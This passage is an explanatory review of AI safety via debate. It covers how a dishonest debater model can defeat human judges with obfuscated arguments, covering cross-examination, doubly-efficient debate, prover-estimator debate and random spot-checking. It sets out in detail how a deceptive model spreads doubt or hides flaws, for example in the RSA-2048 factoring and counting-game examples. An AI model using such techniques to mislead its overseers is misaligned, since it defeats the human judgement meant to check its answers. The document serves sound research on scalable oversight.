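Now suppose that a state has a million bits and the judge can read only a few thousand. The dishonest debater can then describe B only loosely, in a way that fits many exact states. This does little harm in the first round because A and C are definite. Running the machine forward from A gives one exact halfway state, and the example assumes that running it backward from C does too. These two states must differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks what value that bit has in B. If the answer matches the state reached from A, then B cannot lead to C and the second half is wrong. If it matches the state that leads to C, the first half is wrong.

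In the next round, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are also described only loosely. The dishonest debater says that the machine is in state X at step i, in state Z at step j, and in state Y midway between them. Exponentially many versions of Y may follow from some version of X, and exponentially many may lead to some version of Z, but no version does both. Asking about single bits no longer helps, because a thousand answers still leave 999,000 bits unspecified. If the honest debater attacks the first half, its opponent picks a version of Y that follows from X, and if it attacks the second half, its opponent picks one that leads to Z. "The iceberg's displacement" gave a dishonest debater the same freedom on a smaller scale.

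A copy saved at the start of the debate removes that freedom, because it has no information about which part of the computation will be disputed. Barnes and colleagues assume that, for every step k, there is a definite state Sₖ such that the dishonest debater's copies, asked about any bit of the state, give the value in Sₖ more than half the time. Together these states form a complete record of the claimed computation. Nobody could write the record down, but the honest debater can play as if its opponent had published it. It repeatedly picks a half that contains an error until it has narrowed the dispute to a single wrong step, from Sⱼ to Sⱼ₊₁.

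One step of a Turing machine involves only a few bits, so the judge can read all of them. If the dishonest debater reports their recorded values, the judge sees that the step breaks the machine's rules. If it changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks the saved copies for that bit. Each copy gives the recorded value more than half the time, so the chance that ten copies all give the changed value is below 1 in 1,000. If the copies split evenly on a bit, the honest debater can quote their contradictory answers.

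Cross-examination raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP because the state no longer has to fit into the transcript. A debater can instead obtain any bit of it from a copy. Barnes and Christiano describe the resulting hope that debate could reward any correct answer that had an argument whose individual steps a person could follow, even if the whole argument was exponentially large.

### What the honest side still has to know

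In the Turing-machine game, the honest debater has to know what its opponent claims about the middle of the computation and which half of the claimed computation is wrong. Cross-examination reveals only the opponent's claim. The proof assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power, so it can find the wrong half by running the machine itself and comparing the results.

If n is 60, running the first half takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 18 years at a billion steps per second. A bounded debater could ask for and learn any bit of its opponent's record and still not know which half to challenge.

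An obfuscated argument exploits this gap, and it can do so with every detail settled in advance. Barnes and Christiano give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater has to argue that it has none apart from 1 and itself. It picks a number X and makes two claims:

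(1) RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
(2) RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, other than itself.

It chooses X so that each claim looks about equally likely to be true. An opponent who could reliably tell which claim to attack could use that ability to factor the number.

Cross-examination achieves nothing here. If the honest debater asks a hundred saved copies of its opponent what "prime factor" means, they all give the same correct definition. If it asks whether claims (1) and (2) are true, they all say yes to both. The dishonest debater has committed itself to everything at the start, as the rule was meant to ensure, so there is no inconsistency to show the judge. The dilemma that cross-examination creates for a dishonest debater relies on the unstated assumption that someone can recognise the flaw when the answers are consistent.

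The honest debater could also ask a copy where the error is. Even a candid copy could answer only that at least one of the two claims is false and that it does not know which, and the honest debater already knew that. A saved copy can reveal only what the debater that made the argument knew at the time, and that debater could not check the argument's claims.

In the formal tree of implications, the dishonest debater introduces a new uncertain proposition at each split. It can take these propositions from a numbered list, so that every copy, if asked in advance, would name the same one for the same split. The debater therefore doesn't need to choose propositions to suit the challenge, which could make it more vulnerable to cross-examination.

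Barnes and colleagues report that Barnes came across a case of this kind while playing both sides of a physics debate. The question was whether water would squirt farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets would reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and so a longer jet. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Cross-examination could not have been more thorough, since she was both the questioner and the witness.

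A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument anyway because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other, and they doubted this would work in subjects the judge does not understand.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that RSA-2048 itself would defeat a real debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that proving a number composite is much easier than ruling out every factor. They saw no such weakness in the dishonest arguments they had built for their physics questions. In their December 2020 update, they list cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity only, and say that the full set of rules does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

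### Why bounded debaters reach only MA

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater is bounded, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own computing power. For debaters that run in polynomial time, these are the conclusions in MA.

The reasoning is roughly that surviving a debate is evidence for an argument only if the honest debater would have found a flaw had there been one. A polynomial-time debater can examine only polynomially many steps, some of which it may choose at random. If that search is good enough to find a flaw, the judge could have the argument written out and run the same search on it. MA is the class of problems whose answers can be verified this way, by a randomised polynomial-time check of a written argument. Barnes and Christiano make the same point in practical terms, writing that anyone able to check that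 many steps can have both debaters write out their proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human look for mistakes.

They admitted that a restriction to MA might sound academic, but they believed it had caused serious problems in their debates between people. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write, in any reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. A physicist's concepts keep her reasoning short, and she trusts them partly from experience. If she replaces them with steps a layperson can follow, the argument may become so long and unfamiliar that she can no longer be sure of spotting an error in it. A model that has learned useful concepts from its training data may face the same difficulty.

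Debate could still verify some arguments that are too large for a person to check unaided. But Barnes and Christiano thought that those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used for training, and that many important decisions have no justification that small.

### Writing the whole argument in advance

A reader commenting on the December 2020 update proposed a way to work within this limit. Before the debate, each debater would write a detailed argument in language the judge can understand, then read the other's. During the debate, either could quote short passages from the opponent's text. If the honest debater quoted a passage and called it unsupported, the opponent would have to produce the sentences that supported it.

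Barnes replied that this works, but only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write down in full. With polynomial-time debaters, it gives MA instead of the PSPACE the team had hoped for, because the debate takes at least as long as the argument. She added that the proposal was close to how she expected debate to run in practice.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* develops this idea into a protocol with proofs. The task is a program of T steps, which may be a plan in ordinary language. Some steps ask for a human judgement. The theory represents these judgements as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no in a single step. When a debater consults the oracle, this stands for the model predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's own consultations use up human time. The basic protocol has three steps:

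1. Debater A writes out a transcript of the entire program, including the human answers it predicts.
2. Debater B names one entry that it says is wrong, together with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step, consulting a person at most once.

If A's transcript is correct, B cannot refute it, whatever B chooses. If A's final answer is false, some entry must be wrong, and B can find it by running the program. The protocol is therefore complete (an honest debater can defend a true claim) and sound (an honest debater can refute a false one). Either debater can play honestly in about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The extra power doesn't help the opponent, because any false step must still appear in a transcript that B can check from beginning to end.

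The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan tells A to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A gives its reasons for including or rejecting each study in the literature. If B disputes a rejection, human raters judge only whether that study has the flaw A alleges. The model can also propose the plan and justify it in writing, and B may then challenge the justification line by line. This extension covers problems in NP and MA where checking the proof may require many human judgements.

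The paper counts this as debate with cross-examination, but the basic protocol questions no copies. It relies only on the judge's freedom to read selected parts of the transcript. Copies are unnecessary because A's written transcript commits A to its answers before B chooses a target. Only the version with random steps uses copies, to supply the random numbers.

For comparison, the paper also proves a result without cross-examination, using the halving game, where the judge has to read a complete state of the program for every round. The bounds below leave out constant factors, and use S for the amount of memory the program uses and l for the length of one question to a human.

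| | Without cross-examination | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Work for an honest debater | T log T | T log T |
| Work for the judge | S log T | l log T |
| Questions to a human | a fixed number | a fixed number |

For a program with about a billion steps, ten million bits of memory, and thousand-bit questions to people, log T is about 30, so cross-examination cuts the judge's work from roughly 300 million units to 30,000. The honest debater's work stays the same. For unlimited debaters, cross-examination enlarged the set of questions that debate could settle. Here both protocols can handle any polynomial-time computation, so cross-examination reduces the judge's work without enlarging that set.

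*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits the judge has to read. Suppose the question is what a circuit of s logic gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob chose, and three more for the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

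They then apply the same idea to judging. Alice writes out every step of the judge's reasoning about a longer debate, and Bob points to a mistake in it. This protocol provably lets the judge settle any question that an ordinary polynomial-length debate could, while reading a number of bits proportional to log n. No protocol can do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires the judge to read at least log n bits. These theorems assume all-powerful debaters, so they limit the judge's work but not the honest debater's. Obfuscated arguments cause problems by making the honest debater's work too hard.

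Doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debater's work, but its guarantee covers only arguments that the debaters can write down in full and that a person with enough patience could check in full. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are sound, apart from random variation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy when no human-checkable argument of polynomial length exists. The paper's presentation at ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference, still listed obfuscated arguments as future work.

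### Recursion brings the problem back

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post from the same project, examines what happens when the written argument would be too long. Under a common assumption in computer science, any computation can be rewritten in human-checkable steps with only a polynomial increase in length, but that increase can still be too large to be practical. A model might answer quickly with heuristics learned in training, while a version people could check would need as many steps as there are items in its training data. Making debaters write out the longer version would lose the advantage of having the model.

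The post therefore adds a second oracle, which represents the debaters' heuristics. This oracle can answer questions that the human oracle cannot, and each of its answers can be expanded into a longer computation that people can check. Either oracle may return "I don't know".

Recursion now looks attractive again. A writes a short transcript that relies on the heuristics, and B disputes one heuristic answer. A expands only that answer into human-checkable steps, B disputes one of those, and the judge checks it. If the transcript contains a thousand heuristic answers and each expands into a thousand steps, expanding everything takes a million steps, but the debate takes only about 2,000. With four such levels, the full expansion takes a trillion steps and the debate takes about 4,000.

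Debate runs into trouble when the heuristics can't determine the answers. A can still fill in yes or no for all thousand, and perhaps only one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. B has to choose one answer for A to expand, and a random choice has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error. To be sure of finding it, B would have to work through all thousand expansions, which takes the million steps that recursion was supposed to avoid.

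Factoring shows that A can do this with little computation. Given a number that is the product of two secret primes, A divides the range of possible factors into a thousand intervals and states, for each interval, that it contains no factor. At most two of those statements are false. B can quickly prove that the number has factors, but cannot tell which intervals contain them.

In this game A writes out the whole top level in advance, and saved copies would confirm every line. But B can check an entry only by expanding it, and cannot expand them all, whereas in the basic protocol B could check each entry by running one step of the program.

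How often such arguments arise outside cryptography is uncertain. A reader of the post suggested that they may be possible only in special cases, because the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves without contradicting itself. The reply was that weak versions are probably common. When asked to find the best of something, a debater often gives its best answer so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, giving the opponent more computing power would settle the matter. Factoring is harder because partial effort reveals almost nothing until someone finds a factor.

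As a fix, the post proposes letting B challenge A's claim to know the answers by planting test problems that B has already solved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took another approach in 2025 with prover-estimator debate.

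## Letting the honest side say that some step is wrong

A debater may know that an argument is flawed without being able to find the flaw. Under OpenAI's rules of February 2020, that knowledge did not help, because Barnes and colleagues treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not point out a flaw in it. When a debate ended early, they told the judge to assume there were no other obvious objections. A dishonest debater could therefore make up a very large, slightly flawed argument and win by default, and they named this as the next problem to work on.

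The simplest remedy is to let the honest debater object that at least one step is wrong without having to say which. The dishonest debater then no longer wins by default, because the judge has a reason to doubt the argument even if every step looks sound. The judge still has to decide how much weight to give such an objection.

In their December 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano present the objection as a reply rather than a new rule. It is the only reply they can find for an honest debater whose opponent claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can't tell which claim is false, but it knows that one of them must be, because it has a good argument of its own that RSA-2048 has factors. The objection is only as strong as that argument, and a dishonest debater can raise the same objection.

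### A sound proof meets the same objection

The honest debater's argument about RSA-2048 relies on a primality test T, which identifies the number as composite. To show that the test is reliable, the honest debater makes two claims:

(1) Lemma L is true.
(2) If lemma L is true, T is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater replies that one of these steps must be wrong, though it doesn't know which, because its own argument shows that RSA-2048 has no factors. The judge has now heard the same objection to both arguments.

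Expanding the steps doesn't reveal which argument is honest. In either argument, the debaters end up at a statement that one calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The statement is always correct in the honest proof, and in the dishonest argument it is wrong only in the rare case that the debaters have reached a range that contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano saw no clever way to tell the two situations apart under their rules, so the judge would have to check enough of the honest proof to be confident that it contained no errors.

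The judge needs some way to tell when the objection is justified, because no fixed policy works. If the judge always accepts it, no long conjunctive argument can win, even a sound one, and debate loses completeness. Always dismissing it lets obfuscated arguments win again, so debate loses soundness.

### Stating the doubt as a probability

Two rules in the December 2020 update let a debater express this kind of doubt numerically. The first changes how debaters earn their reward.

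Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the prize goes to whichever number was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and training teaches both sides to exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating the probability it really believes. With the logarithmic rule, a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be the case. Natural logarithms give these scores, where closer to zero is better:

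| | How often | Honest debater (98%) | Dishonest debater (99.99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 98% | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
| Claim is false | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The dishonest debater still gets the better score in 98 debates out of 100, but it loses so many points in the other two that the honest debater scores higher on average. Barnes and Christiano therefore train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

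This advantage shrinks as the argument grows. Suppose a tree has 1,024 leaves, one of them false, and the debate ends at a random leaf. The honest debater gives that leaf a 99.90% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The honest debater still scores better on average, but by only 0.0013, compared with 0.086 in the example above. The honest debater scores higher only when the debate ends at the false leaf, which happens in about one debate in a thousand.

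The second rule, conditioning, deals with claims whose probabilities depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater argues from A and B, and the honest debater knows that they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If it gives each a 50% chance, the judge may multiply the two and give the argument a 25% chance of being right. Under the conditioning rule, when one debater asks a question, both answer it assuming that the asker's answers to its own earlier questions were correct. The honest debater then gives A a 50% chance and B a 0% chance if A is true, so the product is correctly zero.

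Barnes and Christiano stop at two claims, but the arithmetic extends to longer arguments. With four claims, exactly one of them false and each equally likely to be the culprit, the honest debater says:

- 3/4 for the first claim;
- 2/3 for the second, if the first is true;
- 1/2 for the third, if the first two are true;
- 0 for the fourth, if the other three are true.

If the judge multiplied separate estimates of 3/4 for each of the four claims, the argument would seem to have a 32% chance of being correct. Conditioning each estimate on the earlier claims being true lowers this to zero, without the honest debater having to say which claim is wrong.

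This device also gives the honest debater a specific claim to dispute, since the last claim must be false if the others are true. In the RSA case, it can ask for a debate on whether there is no factor above X, supposing that there is none below. It argues that there must be a factor above X because the number is composite, so the debate returns to the primality test. There, the dishonest debater can use the same device, giving lemma L a 50% chance and claim (2) a 0% chance if the lemma is true. A judge who can check claim (2) will see that this is wrong. But in a proof of a thousand steps, the dishonest debater can spread its doubt across the steps so that its estimates stay at 90% or more until the last nine.

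### Leaves rated 100% and 96%

Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics questions and found that the two sides' estimates can differ very little. A tree already had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between an honest estimate of about 100% and a dishonest one of 96%.

Small doubts like these are enough to defeat a sound argument, even if the dishonest debater never calls any step false. If thirty steps are each 96% likely to be true, independently of one another, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%.

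A judge looking at one such leaf then has to decide whether 100% or 96% is the better estimate. If the honest debater says 99.9%, its estimate does better under the logarithmic rule only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure that the claim is true. If it says 99.99%, the judge has to be 99.3% sure. Barnes and Christiano report that their judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, and they thought this was probably too much to ask. A layperson who is 97% sure of a claim about buoyancy has judged it well but would still rule for the dishonest debater on that leaf.

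The honest arguments also had weak points. One, for a question called "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. Its author thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular node, because the available Wikipedia quotations did not support it well. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. So a dishonest debater who objects that something is wrong somewhere in a long honest argument may be right, even though the conclusion is true.

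### Whether the opponent would have found the flaw

The best answer to an empty objection is that the opponent would have found the flaw if there were one. If the dishonest debater has read a short proof and can't name a faulty line, that is good evidence that the proof is sound. The same failure is weak evidence when the argument requires factoring a 617-digit number. In the RSA-2048 case, the honest debater might well be able to explain this difference to the judge.

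Barnes and Christiano list three situations in which this reply is not available:

- It is false. The argument really is too large for the opponent to search, as may happen when an expert has to replace her own concepts with steps that a layperson can follow.
- It may be true, but the honest debater doesn't know whether it is.
- It is true and the honest debater knows it, but for a reason that it can't convey in a debate, such as an intuition formed by seeing many examples.

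The last case is the most frustrating because the honest debater knows enough to settle the debate, but the rules give it no way to use that knowledge.

Barnes and Christiano looked for visible signs that could take the place of this reply. An obfuscated argument usually differs from the reasons anyone believes its conclusion. But an honest debater may also have reached its answer by shortcuts the judge would not accept, and then has to build a different argument for the debate. Obfuscated arguments are also long, complicated and conjunctive, but honest ones can be too. The team believed it could construct dishonest arguments that passed for honest ones on every physics question it was studying. It also pointed out that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

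A reader of the update noticed that in one of these examples, about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater had given every component the same level of doubt, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw, and Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. The reader also suggested that the honest debater could respond by starting a debate about whether the opponent's argument is the kind that hides its flaws.

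Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another is cleaner, without being able to break the feeling down into steps. She thought debate probably works badly for knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data, and pointed to imitative generalisation, a separate proposal meant to cover such knowledge. She also clarified that an argument that looks suspicious to an expert may still succeed if the expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge.

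She returned to the idea in June 2025 and wrote that a successful version would distinguish arguments in which the debaters could quickly tell which branch contained a flaw, because the structure matched their understanding, from arguments in which they could not. On this view, the primality proof and the factoring argument differ in more than length. Mathematicians have concepts that let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, but nothing similar for locating an unknown factor. A protocol that could detect this difference would let the judge trust some very large conjunctive arguments.

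### Planted test problems

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a direct test of whether a debater knows what it claims to know. In the post's factoring example, where debater A denies that any of its intervals contains a factor without being able to find out, debater B can respond as follows:

1. B picks two primes and multiplies them, so it knows the factors of the new number.
2. B asks a fresh copy of A, which has not seen the debate, whether a certain interval contains a factor of this number.
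3. If the copy gives a definite answer, B may make the test problem the subject of the next round. If the answer is wrong, B can prove it.
4. If the copy replies "I don't know", B has to return to A's original argument and choose a step there.

Cross-examination means questioning a copy of a debater to find out what that debater meant. Here, B already has the answer and is testing whether A can produce it.

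The test works only if B can make problems of the right kind together with their solutions, and if those problems look exactly like the ones that come up in debates. If B picks its primes in an unusual way, A may recognise the test and truthfully say that it doesn't know.

Factoring meets both requirements, but some similar problems do not. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. In a proof-of-work problem, such as the one used in Bitcoin mining, the task is to find an input whose hash has a prescribed form. B can't plant a solution, because finding one means solving the problem. If each problem can specify a different output, planting becomes easy, because B can pick an input, compute its hash, and ask for an input that produces that hash.

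The post considers whether B could always get this flexibility by guessing a solution and, if the guess is wrong, reversing the question so that it becomes right. Debaters would then have to answer the reversed questions too, so a rule meant for bounded debaters would require them to solve intractable problems. For example, it is easy to find out whether a network has a path between two points of at most a certain length. The reversed question is whether there is a longer path that visits no point twice, and no efficient method is known for answering that in general.

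A reader found a simpler weakness. A fresh copy of A can answer "I don't know" to every test, and the debate then continues as though B had never asked. The researchers conceded that refusals would count against A only if someone could show that the test problems were about as hard as the disputed ones. They did not know a useful way to formalise this similarity, and said that a different protocol with better properties was coming.

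### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol that appeared in June 2025, the side that doubts an argument never has to choose a step to attack. It estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and its opponent has to show that those estimates are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the two sides Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, a debate runs like this:

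1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
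4. A second random draw, using Bob's probabilities, marks each subclaim as true or false. If the current claim follows from the subclaims as marked, the result is 1, and otherwise 0. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if it lies in the direction she named, and loses it if it lies in the other.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim as the subject of the next round. Bob's probability for it carries over.
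6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise from round to round, so the human judgement at the end counts most.

The example of four claims with one error shows how this protects Bob. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four subclaims. Bob knows the claim is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. He can't tell which subclaim is wrong, so he gives a 25% chance to each of the four combinations in which exactly one is false. Every random draw then contains a false subclaim, which is consistent with his 0% estimate, and Alice gains nothing. Taken separately, each subclaim has a 75% chance of being true. Alice has to choose one and say whether 75% is too high or too low. If she chooses at random and says it is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, for an average of zero.

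These are the same probabilities that the 2020 conditioning rule produces. They even took the same form in the first version of the protocol, where Bob could make each estimate conditional on the subclaims before it (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate*). Under the earlier rules, the honest debater had to act on the doubt by steering the debate towards the flaw. Now Alice has to act on it by finding a mistake in Bob's estimates, which she can't do if she doesn't know where her own argument fails.

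Brown-Cohen and Irving compare such an argument to a software change that packs all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that the function works, and Alice has no reliable way to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

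### What the theorem proves

The soundness half of the main theorem covers every strategy Alice might use, including obfuscation. Against each one, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to roughly the honest payoff multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 80% of the time, he can hold her to about 80% of what an honest prover would receive. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, as long as she splits each claim into few subclaims. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

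In the proof, Bob starts with uniform guesses. Each step finds a way Alice could tell his estimates from the truth and adjusts them to remove that difference, until no such way is left. Nobody could train Bob like this, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The procedure shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but not whether training would find it.

The completeness half is that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive payoff against any Bob. She always names the right direction and chooses the subclaim where his estimate is furthest from the truth. If Bob has lied, his estimates must at some point move back towards the truth, or the human judgement will contradict them. Because the stakes rise, her gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

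This half needs two assumptions. Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. To see why, suppose Alice defends a true claim with ten subclaims, all true and all necessary. Bob dishonestly gives the claim a 0% chance of being true, then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His estimates are consistent, and each subclaim gets 90%. Alice can correctly object that 90% is too low for one of them, but this exposes an error of only 10 percentage points, although Bob was wrong about the main claim by 100. If the next split also produces ten necessary subclaims, he can reduce the error to one point, and after six such splits to one part in a million.

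This is the dishonest debater's reply to the primality proof, now stated in probabilities. Raising the stakes tenfold each round could compensate, but the honest prover's advantage would then be so small a share of the total that training could hardly detect it. A stable argument limits how fast Bob can shrink his error. Suppose each claim has five subclaims, there are ten levels, and an error at most doubles from the subclaims to the claim above. Training then needs on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal. It could need about ten million in an ordinary recursive debate where the opponent picks subclaims at random.

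Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a review of drug studies as an example of a stable argument. If two-thirds of the studies find that the drug works, those studies are still a majority even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. A long mathematical proof, however, can fail because of a single wrong step. The researchers suggest that debaters could submit the mathematical parts of an argument as proofs for a computer to check, and leave the less exact parts to debate.

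Soundness does not depend on stability, because Bob can spread his doubt over any argument. An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable therefore loses, just as a dishonest one does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Their original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects the error by using the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

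Together, the two halves imply that answering honestly is Alice's best policy if she commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. The paper recommends imitating this order in training by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

Bob also has to know what Alice knows. If she knew which of her four subclaims was false, she could choose a true one, say that 75% was too low, and gain 0.25 every time. When a reader raised this case, Irving replied that the two sides are meant to be the same model or similar ones, with Bob able to see Alice's reasoning or context. He agreed that the result would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model. Another reader asked what would happen if human judges were consistently biased, for instance if they found negative statements improbable. Alice could then write subclaims that made the judge's answers contradict each other,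 and Bob would lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. He said such a bias could make a full human review of every branch go wrong even without debate, although some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of error.

### Barnes's reservations

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* but did not think the paper should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She found the title a bit misleading and expected it to change. The 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

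Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on the 2025 safety case sketch, asked Barnes why she was not more persuaded. He suggested that she might have already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, though the result would still be news to most people who had thought about them. Or she might have thought that proving an efficient strategy exists for Bob was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. The problem in the 2020 update was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in that update.

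The protocol improves on ignoring them all, because it still rewards a true answer if the prover can find a stable argument for it. How much this helps depends on how often such arguments exist, which neither side claimed to know. The 2025 post reported a proof that a claim with enough independent pieces of evidence has a stable argument, but added that people may find it hard to tell whether their evidence is independent. Barnes noted that the argument must also be compact, and that each requirement makes the other harder to meet. Irving added that the prover has to know the answers. Otherwise, someone could re-encode a problem mathematically so that it appeared to have plenty of independent evidence.

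Barnes thought it easy to find questions without such an argument, and cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing translated texts. But she allowed that such questions might be rare. The honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the question needed more experiments with people, and said that most studies since 2018 had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscation.

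Pfau suggested one way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof of theorem X and argue about whether it uses theorem Y, while the judge sees only their arguments. The dishonest debater can offer a different, correct proof. The honest debater then has to appeal to a sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

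Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the protocol on questions about long reading passages. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. The smallest model's estimator stayed at around 60% accuracy, and its prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator rated everything close to 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but models that can't break a claim into relevant parts are a poor test of that explanation. Guan and Hou also say that the results do not refute the protocol. The experiment did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscation, because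 they built no arguments with hidden flaws.

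## Checking randomly chosen steps

When neither debater can say where an argument goes wrong, the judge can spot-check it by picking some of its steps at random and checking only those. In a recursive debate, this becomes random recursion, where a random draw decides which subclaim comes next and each run ends with a ruling on one leaf.

The number of checks needed depends on how common false leaves are. In the 1,024-leaf tree of implications, which has one false leaf, the judge has to check 922 different leaves for a 90% chance of finding it. If 5% of the leaves are false, about 45 checks give the same chance, even in a tree with a billion leaves. If a share f of the leaves is false, m independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^m. For small f, a 90% chance of finding a false leaf therefore takes roughly 2.3/f checks.

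Barnes and Christiano concluded in December 2020 that when debaters can't reliably find the flaws in a large argument, a judge can trust it only if random recursion would find them. It would if the argument is small enough for the judge to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws.

Whether a small chance of exposure deters lying depends on the amount of training. Training may run millions of debates, so a large enough penalty for losing can still discourage lying even if random recursion exposes a false argument only once in a thousand debates. But if it reaches a false leaf only once in a trillion debates, a debater trained on a million debates will almost certainly never lose because of it.

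These figures also assume that the judge never misjudges a leaf. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of leaves, whether true or false. An honest argument then fails 1% of its checks, and an argument with one false leaf in 1,024 fails about 1.1%. Telling those rates apart takes tens of thousands of checks. If 5% of the leaves are false, the argument fails about 6% of its checks, and about a hundred checks are enough to tell it from an honest one.

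### Two arguments that random checks miss

In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues had described two arguments that defeat random recursion. In one, the question is whether any string of 0s and 1s has some property Q. The honest debater has a general argument that such a string must exist, but can't produce one. Its opponent says there is none, arguing that no string beginning with 0 has the property and no string beginning with 1 does either. If the honest debater challenges either case, the opponent splits it again by the next digit.

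The missing string is what mathematicians call a witness. Suppose the strings have 20 binary digits and exactly one of the 1,048,576 possibilities has the property. An honest debater who knows that such a string exists, but has to guess at every split, reaches it about once in a million debates. The argument that RSA-2048 has no factors has the same structure, and its witness is a prime factor.

The honest debater would do better if the debate focused on its own argument that a witness exists. But the February 2020 rules didn't specify which disputed point to pursue, so the honest debater couldn't count on this. To be conservative, the researchers let the malicious debater choose.

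The other example is the counting game, in which the debaters know the exact total for one long range but have only a noisy rule of thumb for its parts. Suppose the true total is 10,000 and the dishonest debater claims 10,100. The rule of thumb gives 5,020 for the first half and 4,970 for the second, which add up to 110 less than the claim. The dishonest debater adds 55 to each and claims 5,075 and 5,025. If the true counts are 4,990 and 5,010, the first claim is 85 too high and the second only 15 too high. The honest debater can't tell which claim is further off, because both are 55 above its own estimates.

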